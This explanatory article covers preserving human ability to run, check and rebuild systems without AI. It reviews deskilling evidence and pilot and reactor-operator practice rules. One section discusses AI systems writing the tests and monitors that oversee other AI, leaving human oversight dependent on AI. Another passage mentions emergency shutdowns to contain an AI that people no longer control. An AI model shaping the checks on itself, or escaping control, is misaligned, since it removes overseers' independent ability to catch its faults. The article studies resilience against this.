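# Deliberately preserving human capacity to operate and rebuild without AI

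## What it means to stay able to work without AI

A human reserve is the skills, people and materials that an organisation or a country keeps so that it can still do a task without artificial intelligence (AI). The practice is older than modern AI. Aviation and nuclear regulators, for example, require pilots and reactor operators to have done their work recently in order to keep doing it. AI creates a similar need in work that relies on trained judgement, such as reading scans, drafting contracts and writing the software on which other services run. People used to maintain these abilities by doing the work every day, but once AI does it, somebody has to decide to maintain them and pay for doing so.

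An organisation can lose its AI for several reasons. The service may fail, or, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the work may change so that part of it falls outside the conditions for which the tool has been validated. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, describes other ordinary ways that AI systems end: vendors withdraw products, regulators intervene, and managers conclude that a system no longer pays. Governments might also switch AI off on purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers emergencies in which authorities restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system that people no longer control, and it recommends preparing society for the harm the shutdown would cause. The resilience measures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include designs that keep people involved so that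 critical functions continue when AI fails through attack, error or unexpected behaviour.

### Operating, checking and rebuilding

"People will take over" can mean that people will operate the service while its AI is unavailable, check the AI's work without using AI, or rebuild a working system after its AI is lost or withdrawn. An organisation can lose any one of these abilities and keep the other two.

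At an imaginary power utility, AI wrote the software that balances supply against demand, opens and closes switches across the network and restores lines after a fault, and AI still updates it several times a week.

Suppose the utility keeps a strong engineering department but no practised control-room crew. Its engineers can check the software for mistakes and rebuild it if necessary, but rebuilding would take months. If the software stops, the utility cannot operate the network in the meantime, because nobody on shift has ever balanced it by telephone and hand-switching.

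If the utility has a well-drilled crew and a few engineers who once built a simpler control system and could build it again, it has a manual fallback, which is a staffed and practised way to keep the service going at a lower level, and a route back to automation. It may still be unable to find a fault in the software it is running, because finding somebody else's mistake in a large system is a different job from building a small system that one understands. The fault might be one line among thousands changed in last week's update, and it might matter only if two particular transformers fail together.

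Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, define "verification capacity" narrowly, as the capability that lets people detect a specified error without the automated checker. To meet this definition, an organisation has to name the error first. A list of qualified reviewers is not enough, nor is a good record from months when the checker was working. Gan and Gan also draw on earlier research that went through 19,265 descriptions of occupational tasks and separated producing a first version from judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. They caution that records of who does which kind of task show where people have a chance to learn, but do not measure what they have learned.

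People disagree about how far the ability to check work can survive without the practice of doing it. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe a new kind of expert who directs AI and vouches for the result but may be unable to produce it unaided. They consider this a real skill that people can cultivate. They also concede that the judgement it requires has historically come from the junior jobs that AI now seems to be eroding, so the skill may last only one generation after those jobs are gone.

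Finally, a utility can lose the ability to rebuild its control system even while its operators and reviewers are still skilled. Say the operators can run the network by hand for a fortnight, and the reviewers catch faults that a tester has planted in updates. Then the vendor permanently withdraws the AI. The utility can't build a replacement because no one there has ever designed a control system from scratch, the reasons for hundreds of design choices were never written down, and the tools that tested the code were also AI services. It has to keep running the network by hand permanently, although manual operation was meant to last only days.

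Frimpong uses the term "capability debris" for the human judgement and expertise that an institution loses by adopting AI and does not regain when it stops using it. The mechanism is plausible, but few cases are documented. Frimpong's example is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong acknowledges that no independently verified account shows what happened to the recruiters' judgement afterwards.

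### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why operators lose the ability to take over from automatic systems. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and opens with earlier researchers' observation that even electric power networks need people to supervise, maintain and improve them. The paper defines an irony as a result directly opposite to the one expected. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

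Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Experienced operators can bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas beginners make it swing above and below the target. The sense of how much to adjust and when fades with disuse, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also need more skill than usual at that point, because they take over when something is already wrong.

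Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall more easily what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to keep track of the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to learn it, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also saw that an automated plant relies on skills its first supervisors gained by running it manually, which their successors cannot be expected to have.

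Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, and someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper when the computer is used because it makes better decisions than a person could. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, with no sound basis for that judgment.

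Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, giving them simulator practice. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get no practice from ordinary work.

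The paper argues from control-room research and does not itself measure how much skill anyone lost, but its argument has lasted. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained. Current proposals still give people the hardest part. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, assigns low-risk or time-critical functions to full automation and puts people in command of strategic or unexpected situations, while warning that stress and information overload impair human decisions in a crisis.

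The operator Bainbridge described in 1983 worked with a controller that human engineers had designed and could in principle explain. At the imaginary utility, AI designed the controller, so the engineers are now in the operator's position.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and supersession

People can come to lack a skill in three ways, and a reserve has a different task in each.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, because a machine now does the work. In an older sense, it means that a job comes to require less skill, whoever does it. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) uses the word both ways in consecutive sentences. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, by Samuel Greengard in Communications of the ACM, traces the concern to the late nineteenth century, when factory machinery took over tasks and the specific knowledge that went with them disappeared. A reserve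 has to deal with the first kind of deskilling, in which a person loses a skill. At the utility, this affects the 55-year-old dispatcher who balanced the network by hand for twenty years but has not done so for the last eight.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill at all, because AI did the work that would have taught it to beginners. It affects the 26-year-old dispatcher. The older colleague may need a refresher course, but the younger one needs the years of experience that the older one had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning a wrong habit from an AI's mistakes. Never-skilling may also be harder to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, conjectures that assessments built to detect a decline will miss that a skill was never learned.

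The evidence for both deskilling and never-skilling is still limited. *AI as Teammate* reports no direct evidence of never-skilling among clinical trainees and treats it as a hypothesis to test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people are often more capable when working with AI but may be less capable without it than before, though the field evidence for this decline is thin and contested.

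Supersession is AI doing things that no human expert has ever been able to do. Suppose the utility's software coordinates two million home batteries second by second, which nobody has ever done by hand. Practice can slow deskilling and training can prevent never-skilling, but supersession leaves no human skill to preserve. The utility could still keep the ability to run a simpler network without the batteries, at a lower level of service. The hardest objection to the whole idea is that such fallbacks may be of little use against far more capable AI.

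### When AI builds the tools that watch AI

Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm becomes more serious when AI also writes the alarm. Suppose that one AI system at the utility writes an update, a second reviews it, a third devises the tests, and a fourth monitors the network and prepares a summary, which managers use to decide whether to approve the update. All their evidence has passed through AI. If the systems share a blind spot, because their training was similar or because one of them built the others, their agreement proves little. A manager who distrusts the reviewing system can have it examined, but only another AI can keep up with it. The managers still have the authority to refuse the update, but they have no grounds for refusing it that don't depend on AI, so human control is no longer independent of the systems.

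Parts of this arrangement already appear in research and policy proposals. In a 2026 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Belinda Mo argues that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it is already widening, and that autonomous research agents will produce experimental results that no person can verify. Some people who want to restrain AI also favour automated review. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a paper by Aaron Scher on how states could verify limits on AI research. One promising option in the paper is automated review that calls in a person only when necessary. This is reasonable because it can protect privacy and trade secrets that a human inspector would see, but it also leaves the people in reserve with few ordinary cases to practise on.

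The law does not yet ensure that people stay able to work without AI. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Gan and Gan observe that it does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would be competent if an automated component were missing.

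Some evidence, however, reaches people without passing through AI or requiring much expertise. For example, customers notice when the power goes out. In Gan and Gan's framework, elementary tests and observable outcomes form a separate channel. Such evidence exposes conspicuous faults, but not a protection setting that is harmless until the worst storm in ten years. To find faults of that kind, the utility needs either a skilled person or a checker whose independence it can establish without asking another AI.

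### The Strategic Human Capacity Reserve

*Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a 2026 ICML position paper, addresses these concerns at the scale of a whole society by proposing research into a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. It describes two trends that compound each other. Deskilling occurs as people lose proficiency in tasks they delegate to AI, and supersession occurs as AI develops capabilities beyond current human expertise. The paper argues that this combination could cause people to lose power to AI, and that existing scholarship on resilience to advanced AI has not treated it as a strategic problem.

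Its central term, strategic resilience, means a human society's ability "to maintain power over critical systems relative to advanced AI". This is a stricter standard than continuity of service. A utility that restores supply within an hour of losing its AI is resilient in the everyday sense, but it has little power over the system if it cannot manage for a month without that AI and must take it back on whatever terms are available. Because the definition measures people against AI, a reserve of people that suffices today could fall short after the next generation of models, even if they have forgotten nothing.

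The proposal lists three subjects for further study: threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development. For the utility, threat modelling would mean deciding which losses to prepare for, since a week's outage, a hidden fault and a permanent withdrawal require different people. Skill measurement would mean finding out how well the staff perform unaided. Policy development would have to settle who pays for the reserve and who can compel a reluctant firm to keep one. In Gan and Gan's accounting, future capacity is whatever survives of present capacity plus whatever practice and training add. The reserve therefore shrinks if nobody exercises it, unlike a stock that a country fills once and then guards.

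Four strategies aim to keep such a reserve in being:

- Manual practice keeps people able to operate a service, through practice minimums, which require a stated amount of work by hand in a stated period, and AI-off drills, in which an organisation runs a real or simulated service with its AI unavailable.
- Human-only red teams look for faults in a system without using AI tools, which exercises the ability to check.
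- Reconstruction exercises test whether people can rebuild a working system from documents, parts and their own knowledge.
- Protecting the expert pipeline, the sequence of training and jobs that turns beginners into experts, means keeping some work for novices even where AI would do it faster, so that the people who staff the drills, red teams and exercises have successors.

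## How fast people lose skills when machines do the work

How much practice a human reserve needs depends on how quickly skills fade without it. Psychologists have measured this for more than a century, usually by training people, keeping them away from the task and then testing them again. Studies of AI are much newer, and most of their participants kept doing the task with AI's help. Researchers then compared their unaided performance (how well they work when the AI they normally use is unavailable) with their own earlier scores or with the scores of people who had no help.

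### Skills that go unused

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles that measured performance before and after a period without practice. Gan and Gan summarise this line of research as showing that unused skills decay faster for cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones. On that pattern, a dispatcher at the imaginary utility would forget the order in which to reconnect lines sooner than how to work the switches. A separate meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found more decay on more mentally demanding tasks. It found that people lost more skill on tasks with a definite beginning and end, such as a start-up sequence, than on continuous ones such as steering.

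*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines 1,344 measurements from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, such as putting a breathing tube down a patient's windpipe. Without practice, people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. If they lost the same share of their remaining gains each month, the survival rate (q), the share of a capability that remains after one period with no practice or training, would be roughly 0.90 a month for accuracy and 0.95 for speed. This conversion is rough because the meta-analysis estimated the loss as a straight line, at 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed.

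These figures describe gains from initial training, so they may overstate how fast someone with twenty years' experience loses skill. They also leave out non-physical work, which includes most of the checking that people would do on AI output. The 1998 results suggest that skill at such work fades faster.

### Pilots who fly with automation

Research in the 1970s on pilots returning from a break found that they kept well-learned control movements but within a few months became worse at recalling procedures, doing calculations and keeping track of their position. Airline pilots who rely on an autopilot hand over much of the same work, even though they are still flying.

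In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the effects of relying on automation by putting 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switching off successive layers of it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they counted significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course. The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well, but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of that position is "flat-out intellectual work".

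The researchers compared how pilots flew with more and less automation, but didn't compare their current flying with their flying years earlier. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because navigating without a map is hard, even for a pilot who practises it.

Gan and Gan cite two studies that looked at practice more directly. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in simulator tests varied with how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach, a closely guided descent to the runway, by hand. Recent flight practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flying experience or the time since flight school. This supports rules that count recent flying instead of career hours, but it does not prove that practice caused the better flying. Nobody assigned practice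 at random, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often.

### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of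 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The doctors did not necessarily lose skill. The detection rate, or how often a doctor finds an adenoma, depends on how many patients have one, how carefully the doctor looks and how well they can recognise one. The rate measures only the combined effect of these factors, and in an observational study, researchers do not assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it.

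The earlier and later patients differed in age and sex. The later group was younger (a median of 59, against 62), which would tend to lower detection, because the doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and only 15 percent of younger ones. It also had a higher proportion of men, who have adenomas more often, and that should have raised detection. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age group, but adjustment can only account for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

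The workload also rose after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients off waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, went from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

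In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the 734 colonoscopies they did with AI, also below their earlier rate of 28.4 percent without it. Weaker skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but so could a change in patients or workload that affected every examination.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, critics argue that real skill loss should also have reduced the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, neither of which fell significantly. This objection is not decisive. The average number of adenomas found fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main detection rate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are rare, and they tend to be larger and so harder to miss.

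Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors accustomed to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That explanation concerns effort rather than skill. The difference matters to anyone planning a reserve, because a doctor whose attention has slipped might recover soon after losing the AI for good, while one who can no longer recognise a subtle adenoma needs retraining.

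Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how well doctors find polyps after they stop using AI. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a substitute for adenoma detection that does not need a laboratory.

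| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but the apparent gain largely reflects which doctors did the examinations, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results fit anything from a small improvement to a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. They also did no better while they had the AI, and may never have come to rely on it.

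Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore wear off after doctors stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, complicates that explanation. It followed a hospital in Yokohama that equipped half of its examination rooms with AI. From 2021 to 2023 the hospital's doctors worked both with and without the tool, yet their unaided detection did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the sample as 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant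 change. Pedersen and colleagues point out, however, that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through experience, which could hide a loss of skill. The study also compared examinations with and without AI, rather than comparing doctors who used AI with doctors who never did.

Larger trials have measured how well doctors detect adenomas with AI available, but not whether using it erodes their unaided skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the sites that received AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. The first author, Jason Dominitz, named deskilling as an open question. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by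 Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that AI helped trainees detect more adenomas, but calls their unaided performance after training the priority for future research.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

Experiments can avoid bias from differences in patients and workloads by randomly assigning who uses AI. Most experiments so far are short and involve people learning something new, so they provide more evidence about never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill) than about deskilling (losing one).

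*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment that Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some students practised with a largely unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, some with an AI tutor that guided them towards a solution, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the unrestricted chatbot and 127 percent higher with the guided tutor than without AI. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the group without AI. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned to do on their own.

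Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar drawback among working programmers. In their trial at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task that required learning a library, a package of ready-made code. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the engineers with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) add in *Managing the Human Fallback* that AI users gained little speed on average. The weakness at finding errors is a bad sign for a reserve, because its reviewers need that skill most. But the quiz covered a library the engineers had just learned, so it does not show that experienced programmers lose abilities they already have.

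Performance can drop after a much shorter exposure. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension with AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked without AI from the start. People don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so reduced effort probably accounts for much of the drop. This makes it more plausible that reduced effort also played a part in Poland.

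*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked a simulated AI for help more often when the penalty for asking was smaller. Those who asked did worse after the help ended, but they may have been struggling from the start.

Other experiments found no lasting harm or were inconclusive. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes work by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people while they used it, with no later loss or gain in skill. It also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined from week to week. That study did not follow a comparison group without AI, so the decline may have another cause.

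The main evidence that novices can keep what they learn from AI comes from customer-support agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and the newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the assistant was out of service, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement.

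Tsipursky suggests that an agent who revises a suggested reply and sees how the customer reacts gets useful feedback that a student who copies a solution does not. None of the studies tested this explanation directly. The outages were not a planned experiment, and one firm's support desk may not resemble other workplaces. More importantly for a reserve, the agents picked up good habits from an assistant that was mostly right, and their results do not show whether they could catch its mistakes.

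### Decay and relearning after AI

No study yet gives a reliable rate of decay for people who work with AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) tries to derive rates from four kinds of evidence, including the Polish colonoscopies, the students' exam scores and a study that linked satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory over three years. Its fastest rate is about 25 times its slowest. The paper attributes the spread to real differences in how firmly people learn different skills, but some of it probably comes from counting other things as forgetting. The students may have scored lower because they never learned the mathematics, and the Polish decline may be due to less effort or a change in patients.

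Longer studies exist, but few of them test what people can do. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) questioned people in three rounds and describes an erosion of skill. But it mostly measured how often they used AI and how confident they felt, which can fall even if ability stays the same. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is better evidence of forgetting, but it does not show how quickly they lost those skills.

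Researchers know even less about relearning. In some early experiments, people usually relearned a skill faster than they had first learned it. A researcher named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. A 55-year-old dispatcher who once balanced the network by hand would therefore probably pick it up faster than a 26-year-old who never did. But these experiments tested simple physical skills on very few people, often the experimenters themselves.

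Tests of retention can also make people look more ready than they are. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. This matters for a control-room crew, whose first attempt may come in a real emergency. The Norwegian trial has a related weakness. It combined all the examinations after the AI's removal, so it could have missed a dip in performance that lasted only a few weeks.

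Nobody has measured how long experts take to regain their unaided ability after years of working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. To measure how fast skills decay and how long relearning takes, such a trial would have to test every doctor on comparable recorded examinations before they start using AI and repeatedly for months after they stop.

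## Manual practice rules and drills with the automation switched off

Nobody knows exactly how fast an expert's unaided skill fades, but the regulators of airlines and nuclear power stations have had to set practice rules. Most of these rules apply to individuals. A qualified control-room team can still fail if nobody has decided who does what when the automation stops, so organisations also need drills that test a whole service with the AI switched off.

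### What airline pilots must do by hand

US regulators mostly give airlines advice about manual flying rather than binding rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysed records of normal flights, incidents and accidents and found that pilots were making more manual handling errors. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page FAA safety alert, therefore encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload is low, and to make clear when they should use the autopilot.

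A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further by encouraging pilots to fly an entire departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight. It also suggested practising with different combinations of equipment, such as leaving the automatic throttle on while turning off the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. The captain decides case by case, after considering the weather, the traffic and the state of the crew.

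The 2017 alert advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This advice came from *Manual Flight Operations*, a recommendation by the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an industry committee that the FAA set up. The committee's working group acknowledged that it knew of no evidence for any specific target. A quota could also do harm, since pilots who are short of manual hours at the end of the month might fly by hand in weather in which they should use the autopilot. But without a quota, an airline can say it encourages manual flying even if its pilots do very little of it.

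In its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA expects every pilot to be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, even for a whole flight. It asks airlines to plan how pilots will regain their skill after an absence, and to ensure that pilots on long flights with extra crew still get time at the controls. It also cautions that the standard hand-flown exercises may not measure pilots' underlying skill, because pilots know them well. One alternative is a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, the automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control.

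The circular is not legally binding, but it lists manoeuvres that binding training rules require pilots to fly by hand. They include flying slowly, recovering from a bounced landing, taking off with a simulated engine failure, and flying the whole climb to cruising altitude. Pilots have to practise several of these in a full flight simulator because they would be unsafe to practise with passengers on board.

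European regulators are more cautious about manual practice on ordinary flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* in 2013 and revised it in June 2025. The agency encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, in normal service, but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise on commercial flights. European airlines' policies vary widely. Some require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA's recommendations are not mandatory, and the agency does not consider the safety concern serious enough to justify a directive.

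The binding US rule on recent practice is much less demanding than the advice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they are to fly within the previous 90 days. They may do these in an approved simulator, and the section does not require them to fly by hand.

A pilot who misses the minimum has to make three more takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, who assesses other pilots for the airline. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot can ask for more before certifying the pilot as proficient.

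Automation may soon weaken the 90-day rule without anyone changing it. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, describes the FAA's proposed criteria for a system that would be the first of its kind on commercial passenger jets. Unless the FAA amends or interprets the rule to exclude automated takeoffs, pilots might be able to count them towards the three takeoffs they need. They would then stay qualified by supervising takeoffs, although the rule was meant to make them practise flying them.

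### How little airlines know about manual flying

Pilots get little manual practice on ordinary flights. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, includes data from three large airlines showing that manual flying averaged less than five minutes per flight. A pilot who made only three such flights in 90 days would meet the binding rule with less than 15 minutes of manual flying.

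The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots fly by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation 90 percent of the time but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Only two of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

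Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This written policy resembled the FAA's advice, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

The airlines' tests did not reliably measure unaided performance either. A pilot who evaluated other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. Asking pilots about their own habits is no substitute for testing them unaided. The auditors describe a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom reported that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet the group averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on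 manoeuvres flown with only basic instruments, on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4.

The audit is now ten years old, and airlines have since had to add more hand-flown manoeuvres to training. The FAA has funded MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, to ask airlines by questionnaire how they responded to the 2017 alert. A questionnaire can record an airline's policy, but measuring how long its pilots actually flew by hand requires flight data.

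More recent evidence suggests that some airlines still know little about their pilots' manual flying skills. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines by the training consultancy International Development of Technology, in which 30% admitted to having limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. The respondents were heads of training and chief pilots, so the more confident answers came from people with a reason to think well of their own programmes.

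Pilots may also avoid practice because their employers monitor how they fly. Airlines routinely analyse flight data for deviations from normal speed, height and course, and a pilot flying by hand will usually produce more of them than an autopilot. The survey's respondents described pilots who feared showing up in the data as "the bad guys". RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept more variation from pilots who are practising. Staff who are measured on speed and consistency would have the same reason to avoid practising without AI, because it would make their figures worse.

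### How reactor operators keep their licences

Reactor operators have to spend far more time on the job to stay qualified. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* rules require an operator at a US nuclear power station to work at least seven 8-hour shifts (56 hours) or five 12-hour shifts (60 hours) each calendar quarter.

Operators who fall short keep their licences, but before resuming their duties they must complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position to which they will return. These hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift. A representative of the plant then certifies that they have done this and that their qualifications are current.

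Every operator also takes part in a continuous requalification programme, sits a comprehensive written examination and passes an annual operating test. The standard programme covers 27 kinds of control action and plant event. Operators rehearse some of these every year, including a loss of coolant, a loss of electrical power and manual control of the water supply to the steam generators. They rehearse others every two years, including stuck control rods and a fault in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of its operators' training needs.

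The shift requirement alone does not guarantee manual practice. An operator could spend all 56 hours watching automatic controls hold a reactor at steady power, the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly. Those hours still keep the operator familiar with the plant, its current condition and the rest of the crew. The rehearsed events and the annual test exercise skills that the operator doesn't use in a quiet quarter.

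The plant must keep operators' examination papers, their answers and records of any retraining until their licences come up for renewal, every six years. The NRC can ask to see the tests or administer them itself, so it can check directly whether operators can handle an abnormal event. In 2016, by contrast, the FAA could not find out how often pilots flew by hand.

These rules may change. In February 2026, the NRC planned to propose revisions to Part 55, its regulations on operators, according to its slides *The Future of Operator Licensing*. A later NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not list Part 55 among the parts affected. The shift and testing requirements were still in force in August 2026.

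### Minimum volume, unaided tests and supervised return

Both professions require a minimum amount of recent work, test what people can do when something fails, and let those who have missed their practice return under supervision.

| | US airline pilots | US reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum volume | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |
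| Unaided test | Required hand-flown manoeuvres in training and checks | Annual operating test, with rehearsed failures of equipment and automatic controls |
| Supervised return | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, one with a simulated engine failure | 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator |

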